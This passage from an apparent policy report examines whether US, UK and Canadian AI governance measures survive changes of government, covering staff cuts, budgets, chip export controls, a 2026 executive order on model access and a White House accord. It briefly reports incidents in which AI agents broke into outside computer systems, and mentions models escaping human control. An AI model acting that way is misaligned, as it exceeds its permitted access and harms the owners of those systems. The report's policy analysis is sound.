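Early reports overstated the cuts at NIST, the testing institute's parent agency. On 19 February, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees, though some of its sources said the number was not final. The same day, Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described the institute as "gutted".

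Axios (2025) confirmed that NIST dismissed staff on 3 March. Its unnamed sources put the number at 73, about one-seventh of the earlier forecast. Of those, 42 worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor subsidies, and none of the 73 were technical staff. One dismissed employee claimed in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) that two-thirds of the semiconductor programme's staff had gone.

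None of these figures shows how many people the AI institute lost. In November 2026, the Associated Press mentioned departures from the institute but gave no number. If the March 2025 dismissals did spare technical staff, the institute kept its testers through that round, although some may have resigned before or since.

The General Services Administration (GSA) made a more complete cut two days before NIST did, when it closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy. It told 18F's staff at about 1 a.m. on 1 March. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85 employees, while Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported around 90. GSA gave no figure, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). In its email to staff, GSA called the office "non-critical" and cited an instruction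 to cut non-essential consulting.

18F helped other agencies build digital services, including the tax authority's free online filing system, but it did not regulate AI. Closing 18F left those agencies' duties unchanged but removed a team they could call on when they lacked the skills themselves.

### The testing centre's directors

The best-documented departures from the testing centre are those of its leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director, left on 5 February 2025 after a year in the post (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left a little over two weeks after the handover and four months before the centre was first renamed.

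In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) relays the Washington Post's report that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday because officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, a company in open dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder version, in which Commerce picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry procedures.

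In both accounts, the centre lost a director with recent experience building advanced models. The Post's version is more troubling for the centre's future, because few people outside the leading companies have that experience, and an administration that distrusts one of those companies has even fewer candidates.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over the centre and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, also became the centre's acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November.

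The centre's public reports seem to have stopped for reasons other than this turnover. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to the White House, dated 26 June, about the reported order to stop. That was more than three weeks before Fall resigned. The centre also kept publishing other work under both Fall and Raman, so its staff were evidently still able to publish. A temporary head may find it harder to defend the centre in disputes with the White House, or to persuade a researcher to give up a company salary to join it.

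### Ten million dollars a year

The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The Institute for Progress calculates that a temporary loan from a government technology fund brought the total for the 2026 fiscal year to about $15 million.

The institute estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside contracts. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in Trump's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million, close to what the UK spends. It also calculates that spending the same share of the government budget as the UK does would take $850 million, but this comparison means little because testing a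 model does not cost more in a country with a larger budget.

The small budget predates the change of government. Congress set the same $10 million maximum for 2024, when Biden was president. Trump's administration has asked for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, would have supported the $100 million that Obernolte proposed and then withdrew. The centre has been short of money under both parties, while its list of tasks has grown.

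### What usually happens when presidents change

Ordinary handovers cause fewer departures than there were in 2025. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, tracks the careers of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. It finds that senior career officials were more likely to leave after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's.

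Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu studied both departures and performance in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data to identify which employees belonged to the president's party. Political appointees turned over with each change of party, but the researchers found no such cycle in the career civil service as a whole. The two studies are compatible because senior officials are a small part of the workforce.

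Spenkuch and his colleagues measured the performance of officials who manage government contracts. They compared each official's contracts under a president of the same party with those under a president of the other party. This rules out the explanation that one party's supporters are better at the job. Cost overruns were higher under a president of the other party, by about 8 per cent of the average overrun. The researchers think the most likely reason is lower morale.

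A measure can therefore lose some of its practical effect even if everyone stays. The effect found in the studies was modest, though, and contracts are much easier to score than tests of AI models. Both sets of records also end before 2025, when the administration dismissed recent hires in large numbers and paid others to resign. Because the studies cover changes of president without a policy of cutting staff, they probably understate the losses when there is one.

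### Savings, borrowed managers and the Tech Force

Trump and his staff defended the cuts as a way to shrink a wasteful bureaucracy and reduce the deficit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found in March that no large-scale public evidence of the promised savings had emerged, and that the government had spent more in 2025 than in 2024. Total spending is a crude test, since much of it goes to pensions, health care and interest, which staff cuts do not reduce. The possible savings on AI staff were small. Even at $350,000 each, 250 recruits would cost about $88 million a year, and agencies that replace them with contractors may pay more.

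A better argument for the cuts is that a new president needs people who will carry out his priorities, and that AI skills go out of date quickly enough for regular turnover to be healthy. The administration's recruitment scheme, the Tech Force, fits this argument. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, announced it in late 2025 to hire about 1,000 mostly young technologists for two-year terms.

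In May 2026, only about ten of Tech Force's roughly 200 hires had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. By November it had 500 engineers, half its target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

That is twice the number Biden's programme had recruited after a year. But OPM data in May showed that the government had lost more than 16,500 IT staff since Trump took office. Neither number measures AI expertise directly, because many of those who left ran networks or help desks, and many Tech Force recruits will modernise old software.

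The scheme also borrows managers from technology companies. They take unpaid leave from their employers and may keep company shares they have earned but do not yet fully own. Justice Department lawyers approved this arrangement. At least 15 candidates were in line for these posts in May. Participating companies can nominate their own employees, and FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* lists OpenAI, Google's public sector business, xAI and Palantir among them.

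Borrowing managers gets around the pay problem and brings in people who know current systems. But these managers have a financial interest in companies that their agencies may buy from or oversee. The risk depends on the post, since a manager who judged an AI developer's safety tests would have far more opportunity to favour it than one who helps a housing agency replace its databases.

### How long does it take to rebuild?

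Biden's programme took a year to recruit 250 people, and the Tech Force took about as long to put 500 to work. Jobs that involve secret information take longer to fill. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months and the highest levels take six months to more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens.

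Rehiring is quicker where the people are still available. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025) describes many agencies that, to keep services running, had to rehire workers they had just dismissed. An AI specialist with a better-paid company job has less reason to return. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the National AI Initiative Office under Biden, told Bennett that the dismissals would also make other candidates hesitate. The Tech Force's 500 recruits suggest that the dismissals have not stopped young engineers from applying, but experienced researchers may still be staying away.

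The testing centre can partly make up for a small staff by bringing in outside experts. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites them to join as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations. The centre's own staff still have to choose the tests, handle confidential access to models and judge the results.

Staff loss is harder to reverse in practice than revocation. A president could reissue Biden's AI order in a day, but agencies would need a year or more to assemble the people to carry it out. Losing a team with years of shared experience is close to permanent, since a later government can refill the posts but may never get the same people back.

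A loss of staff can be politically easier to reverse than the repeal of an order. Trump is unlikely ever to restore an order he promised to repeal, but in April 2025, within weeks of the dismissals, his budget office told agencies to recruit experienced AI staff. Hiring did not require him to admit that the earlier policy had been right.

The new staff may not stay long either. The first Tech Force recruits started in May 2026, so their terms will begin to expire in May 2028, eight months before the next president takes office. Some may stay on, and *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make that easier. Without the bill, many of the people hired to carry out the agencies' AI duties could be leaving just as the next government takes over.

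## Does a national security rationale make AI measures last?

A measure's budget, staff and legal basis depend on continued political support. One proposed way to keep that support is to justify the measure on national security grounds. Republicans and Democrats both want to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from China, hackers and terrorists, so a new government should have less reason to cancel a measure that serves this aim.

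Siddiqui and colleagues come close to arguing that a national security rationale makes AI measures last. They count restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips among the main continuities between the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations, and they expect the interests behind those restrictions to keep driving policy. Some evidence for this view comes from Congress, where Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs a bill on chip exports championed by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican.

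Critics mostly accept that security measures can last, but they dislike the measures that do. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concedes that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but fears that a secret process run at the White House's discretion will become permanent without input from researchers or the public. Amos Toh raised a similar objection to the secrecy around the testing centre.

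### Chip export controls

Chip controls are the oldest test of the claim. Trump's first administration began them in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. The table lists the main decisions since October 2022.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's Commerce Department requires licences to export advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China |
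| October 2023 | It extends the rules to chips that Nvidia had modified to fall just below the first limits |
| January 2025 | In Biden's last week, it publishes the "diffusion rule", which would limit chip sales to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Trump's administration blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under Biden's rules |
| May 2025 | It announces the withdrawal of the diffusion rule |
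| July 2025 | It decides to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | It agrees to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese developers' use of chips in data centres abroad |

The diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and the rest faced caps. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries in the middle group.

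A finished regulation usually has more protection than that. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip rules, exempts them from the usual requirement to take public comments and from most court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress gave Commerce a lasting power to restrict exports for security reasons and left it free to change which chips it restricts. The power has therefore survived two changes of party, though Commerce's use of it has varied widely.

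Many of the swings in export policy did not follow a change of government. Trump's administration blocked exports of the H20 chip and then allowed them within about three months. The tightening of November 2026 came during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.

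Changes in the rules also had less immediate effect on sales than one would expect from their text. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, as Lau and colleagues reported.

Both parties have kept the aim of staying ahead of China, but officials disagree about how to achieve it. Some think that selling China older chips keeps its developers dependent on American suppliers, while others think it helps them catch up. Officials can justify either allowing or restricting these sales on security grounds, so a security rationale doesn't protect either policy from reversal.

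### Can Congress fix the limits in law?

Congress has written one national security measure on AI into law. In August 2023 Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and quantum computing. He signed his general AI order less than three months later. Trump revoked the general order but left the investment order in place, and in December 2025 he signed a defence act that put the investment rules into law.

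The act also expanded them. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that Congress added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the covered technologies, and countries such as Russia and Iran to the covered destinations. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to put the changes into effect. The same president issued both orders in the same year, and only the one aimed at a foreign rival survived, which is good evidence for the security argument. But the investment order was also much narrower and gave American AI developers fewer new duties to object to.

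Chip controls have had a harder time in Congress. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. In 2026 three other measures came much closer to passing, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

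- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way of tracking exported chips, so that buyers could not quietly pass them on to China.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies.

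On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the final defence package, but they were not yet law. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's 50 to 46 vote that month to start debate fell short of the number needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Still, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

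Unlike the 2018 statute, the AI Overwatch Act would take a choice away from the president, but it is unclear for how long. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in the draft they saw, while Eastland, writing a few days later, reports a ban of at least 18 months. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 could end in mid-2028, before the next president takes office.

The bill's main limit on sales would also let Commerce continue to license the H200, the most disputed decision, because that chip is one generation older than Blackwell. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so Congress would be giving legal force to a limit he already accepts.

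### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 set out how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI and made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary tests of companies' models. A companion framework banned some uses, including unlawful discrimination and removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

The memorandum's security purpose only delayed its revocation. It stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Trump cancelled it on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" both the memorandum and its associated guidance.

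Trump's memorandum covers many of the same subjects with different priorities. It criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and puts rapid adoption first. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) summarises this change as a move away from "cautious governance first". Agencies must still test AI systems for reliability and security, obey the Constitution and privacy law, and hold commanders responsible for their use of the systems. The memorandum also calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, as consistent as possible with OMB's civilian memo, M-25-21. Some of the Biden procedures that OMB kept may therefore return to the security agencies through Trump's own guidance.

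### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Three days before he replaced the memorandum, Trump signed an order on government access to the most capable AI models. Officials were growing alarmed at the time by the cyber abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) refers more generally to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced capabilities.

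Trump had nearly signed a stronger version in May but backed out, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. That draft asked companies for access 90 days ahead, and the final order reduced this to 30, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* (2026) reported.

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows.

1. The NSA, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, helps develop a classified benchmark for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
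2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is above the benchmark's threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.
3. If the model is above the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include operators of power grids or hospitals, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can exploit them.

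Developers do not have to take part, and this section of the order may not be read as authorising a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies nevertheless cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That is probably true of models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer. It is harder to see how the agency could test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

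The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked AI order. The reporting duty in Biden's order is the closest equivalent to the new framework.

| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Above a published computing threshold | Above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
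| What officials receive | Information about training, security and tests | The model itself |
| Deciding agency | Commerce Department | NSA |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

Trump's version has less legal force, but it could give the government more useful evidence. Under the 2023 duty, officials had to rely on a company's account of its own tests, while an agency with access to a model can run its own. The new order also avoids one objection to Biden's, that computing power is a poor measure of danger, by using a model's capabilities as the measure instead.

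### How the framework has worked since June

The government began intervening in model releases before the framework was ready. According to De Mooy, during the roughly eight weeks agencies spent designing it, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

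So the order's ban on licensing gives developers limited protection. It restricts how officials can read one section of the order, but does not stop the government from using other powers, such as export controls. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel they had to follow the voluntary process. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system.

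White House officials finished the framework by the beginning of August but have not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained that neither the officials nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". His statement confirms that at least one leading developer took part, but it is not evidence of the tests' quality.

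Outsiders know about the framework's scope mainly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report based on three unnamed sources, says the framework exempts open-source models. Politico's sources said it also exempts cheaper products. If the Axios report is right, the framework does not cover open-source models such as China's GLM-5.2, which the government's own testing centre had already found to have strong cyber abilities.

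### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

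The companies later agreed to some deadlines. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams and announce how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum standards for these controls, CNA reported. Because the companies set the standards themselves, meeting the deadline will not show that the controls are strict.

If a later president dropped the accord, some of its effects might last, since a company that has hired auditors and told investors about them could find it awkward to dismiss them. The White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Until it does, the accord has the same weak legal form as the promises companies made to Biden.

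On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the administration's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies and infrastructure operators (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

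The choice of an intelligence chief puts security at the centre of AI policy, including parts that have little to do with spying or war. But it gives the Force no special protection, because Trump created it without a statute and its senior members will normally leave their posts when he does.

Other departments are beginning to organise around the Force, which could make its work slightly harder to abandon. In October the Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that it absorbs the work of an AI task force the department had announced only that January. Career prosecutors may keep using the new task force's guidance after Trump leaves, even if the Force is disbanded.

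### What gets lost

The security rationale narrows what a measure covers. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 assesses cyber capabilities, so a model that gives biased hiring advice could pass. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from the safety concerns in Biden's order, such as whether AI acts in line with human values, towards protecting systems from attack.

Trump's June memorandum forbids the security agencies to use AI for censorship, "ideological bias" or unlawful surveillance, but it does not mention discrimination. EPIC, a privacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text pays "lip service" to civil liberties. Defenders could answer that existing law against discrimination still applies and that M-25-21 covers civilian agencies. That is fair as far as legal rights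 go, but the Biden framework's explicit ban gave officials a reason to check a system before using it. A person who relies on the general law usually has to discover the harm first.

Narrow measures, such as a rule that covers only cyberattacks, also give a new government less to object to. Biden's AI order might have lasted longer without its passages on equity and trade unions. But supporters of broader protections would then need separate measures, which may be easier to cancel.

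Secrecy is a second drawback. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would take time and resources, but the centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the Defense Department.

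Secrecy may also favour large companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), White House officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the threshold can plan its release dates around a review, while its smaller competitors have to guess what the threshold is.

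The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues for secrecy, saying that the science of testing is so immature that the government has little to hide yet, and that early knowledge of a model's cyber abilities is worth keeping private because it helps with both attack and defence. This is a good reason to classify test results and methods, but a weaker one to classify the threshold. De Mooy points out that export controls have long separated the two. Regulators publish the encryption strength or processor speed that brings a product under the rules, and keep their own assessments secret.

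Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether a measure has lasted. A later government could stop testing models, or lower its standards, without cancelling a public rule. Congress might learn of the change through classified briefings, but companies' customers and outside researchers probably would not.

The third drawback is that officials can use security powers against companies they dislike. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers. The law firm Crowell & Moring listed the clause as a main point for clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

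The administration can defend the clause on military grounds. Its policies include preventing companies from switching off or secretly altering AI systems that soldiers depend on, and a government that could not drop an unreliable supplier would be taking a real risk. But "pattern of conduct" is vague, and the same policies rule out "ideological bias", a term officials could interpret to suit themselves.

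Anthropic is the obvious company to worry about because it was already in open dispute with the administration, but the evidence that officials singled it out over its models is mixed. Its nineteen-day shutdown was harsher than anything De Mooy reports for OpenAI. However, OpenAI also had to delay a full release, and Anthropic's models did have unusual cyber abilities. Public criteria would let outsiders check whether the government had treated the two companies alike.

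### Did the framing or the technology produce the 2026 order?

A security rationale may have helped bring back government review of AI models under Trump. He revoked Biden's order, then signed one with some of the same aims once officials presented them as cybersecurity. But Biden's reporting duty also had a defence rationale, and Trump still ended the instruction to impose it.

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, AI that could break into well-defended computers was mostly a forecast. By the time he signed the new order in June 2026, Mythos had made it a practical problem for the officials who protect government networks. This change in the models explains the order's timing much better than the national security framing does, and it suggests that a Democratic president would have acted too.

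New capabilities did not force a particular response, however. Trump abandoned the May draft even though Mythos, an alarming model, already existed. The national security framing probably had more influence on the design. A president who objects to regulating AI can accept a voluntary review led by an intelligence agency more easily than compulsory reports to a civilian one. Another government might have responded to the same models by giving Commerce's testing centre more money and publishing its results.

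Executive Order 14409 has not yet faced a change of president, and it is legally no stronger than Biden's order. Trump's successor could cancel it in January 2029 as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's. It might still be kept or replaced, because the successor will also have to deal with models that can attack computer networks.

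## What lasted in the United Kingdom and Canada?

New governments can be slow to repeal the statutes they inherit, even in Britain and Canada, where repeal is easier than in the United States. Within days of taking office in July 2024, Labour stopped the Conservatives' scheme for sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, but Parliament did not repeal the act behind it until December 2025.

Neither country had a general AI statute for a new leader to repeal. The British measures were a policy paper, a testing institute and a spending promise. Canada had an internal government directive, a very new institute and a bill stuck in committee. Both cases are therefore evidence of how AI measures fare in a parliamentary system with no general AI statute.

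### What Labour kept from the Conservatives

In a March 2023 white paper, Rishi Sunak's government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five principles to AI in their own fields. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. The government did not plan a new AI regulator, but it expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles.

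One reason to delay legislation was the pace of AI development. In a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness told MPs that every nation would eventually have to legislate, but that a British law takes about a year and the next AI models would arrive within six months. The Conservatives left office without introducing the duty on regulators.

Labour kept the white paper's division of responsibility. In *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), a written answer from July 2025, the technology minister told Parliament that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

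The AI Safety Institute looked more vulnerable, because Sunak had championed it personally and it was only eight months old when he lost the election. But it also had support outside his government. In May 2024, five weeks before the vote, the Commons science committee urged the next government to keep empowering the institute to recruit, Research Professional News reported. The committee also called it a "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models.

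### A new name and a larger budget

Labour kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 (Kyle, 2025).

In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and added that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This slightly oversimplified the institute's history, because at its launch in November 2023 Sunak's government had named bias and misinformation among the risks it would explore.

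But the redirection was milder than the American one that followed four months later. Kyle kept the risk of AI systems escaping human control on the institute's agenda and added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed the resilience of society and the manipulation of people's views among its research areas.

The AI Security Institute's resources grew under Labour. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million in 2023. In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. By June 2026 the institute put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, compared with just over 30 on an earlier, undated page. In October 2026 the government promised an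 additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The institute spent that money on the work its founders had intended. According to the 2025–26 annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. It has therefore kept its purpose and gained practical effect since the change of party, although it still has no legal power over companies.

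### A second change of prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, who had resigned, on 20 July 2026 (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). Both men belong to the Labour Party, yet Burnham reorganised AI policy more than Starmer did after defeating the Conservatives. He abolished DSIT, which Sunak had created in 2023, and divided its work among other departments.

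The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. In September, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and previously Starmer's AI adviser, became the taskforce's security adviser and the institute's vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

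A move closer to the prime minister may give the institute more influence, but the reorganisation also had costs. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quotes a consultant who had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Ball also worries that Burnham has spread AI policy so thinly that no minister will take charge of it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

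In September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The wait overlapped with the move between departments, though the move may not have caused it.

### The cancelled supercomputer that came back

However, in August 2024 Labour cancelled its predecessor's promises of £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for a related AI computing fund, Times Higher Education reported. The university had already spent £30 million on infrastructure for the machine, according to Engineers Ireland.

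Ministers blamed the public finances. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, claimed the Conservatives had left a £22 billion gap, and DSIT said they had promised the Edinburgh money without putting it in a budget. Conservatives have repeatedly disputed this. Officials may also have doubted the project itself, since DIGIT cites a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials said it made "little strategic sense".

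Ten months later, Reeves committed up to £750 million to a very similar machine at the same university, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge*. The government also promised to expand the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. Construction in Edinburgh had begun by 25 June 2026, and the site should be ready in autumn 2027, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. EPCC expects the machine to be about fifty times as powerful as the current national supercomputer.

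The Labour government that cancelled this project in 2024 later restored most of the money, probably because it had by then made AI central to its plans for economic growth. At the end of 2024, the project would still have counted as a casualty of that year's election. The £30 million already spent may have helped Edinburgh's case, because another site would have had to start from nothing. Researchers did not recover the time they lost to the cancellation.

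### The law Labour has not introduced

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won a majority of more than 150 seats, enough to pass such a law, but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with Trump's administration. That October, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), the minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* by describing the institute's commitment to scientific research on serious risks.

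The government's language became firmer in 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary". But the legal changes he offered to explore would be part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

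A committee of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs has since made a detailed case for a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Companies don't have to give the institute a model before release, report incidents to it, or act if its assessment differs from their own. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

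Twelve days later Burnham warned MPs that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cyber bill, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* includes no commitment to a law on the most powerful models. The second change of prime minister had made AI more prominent but had not produced the promised AI bill.

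### How Canada's AI bill died

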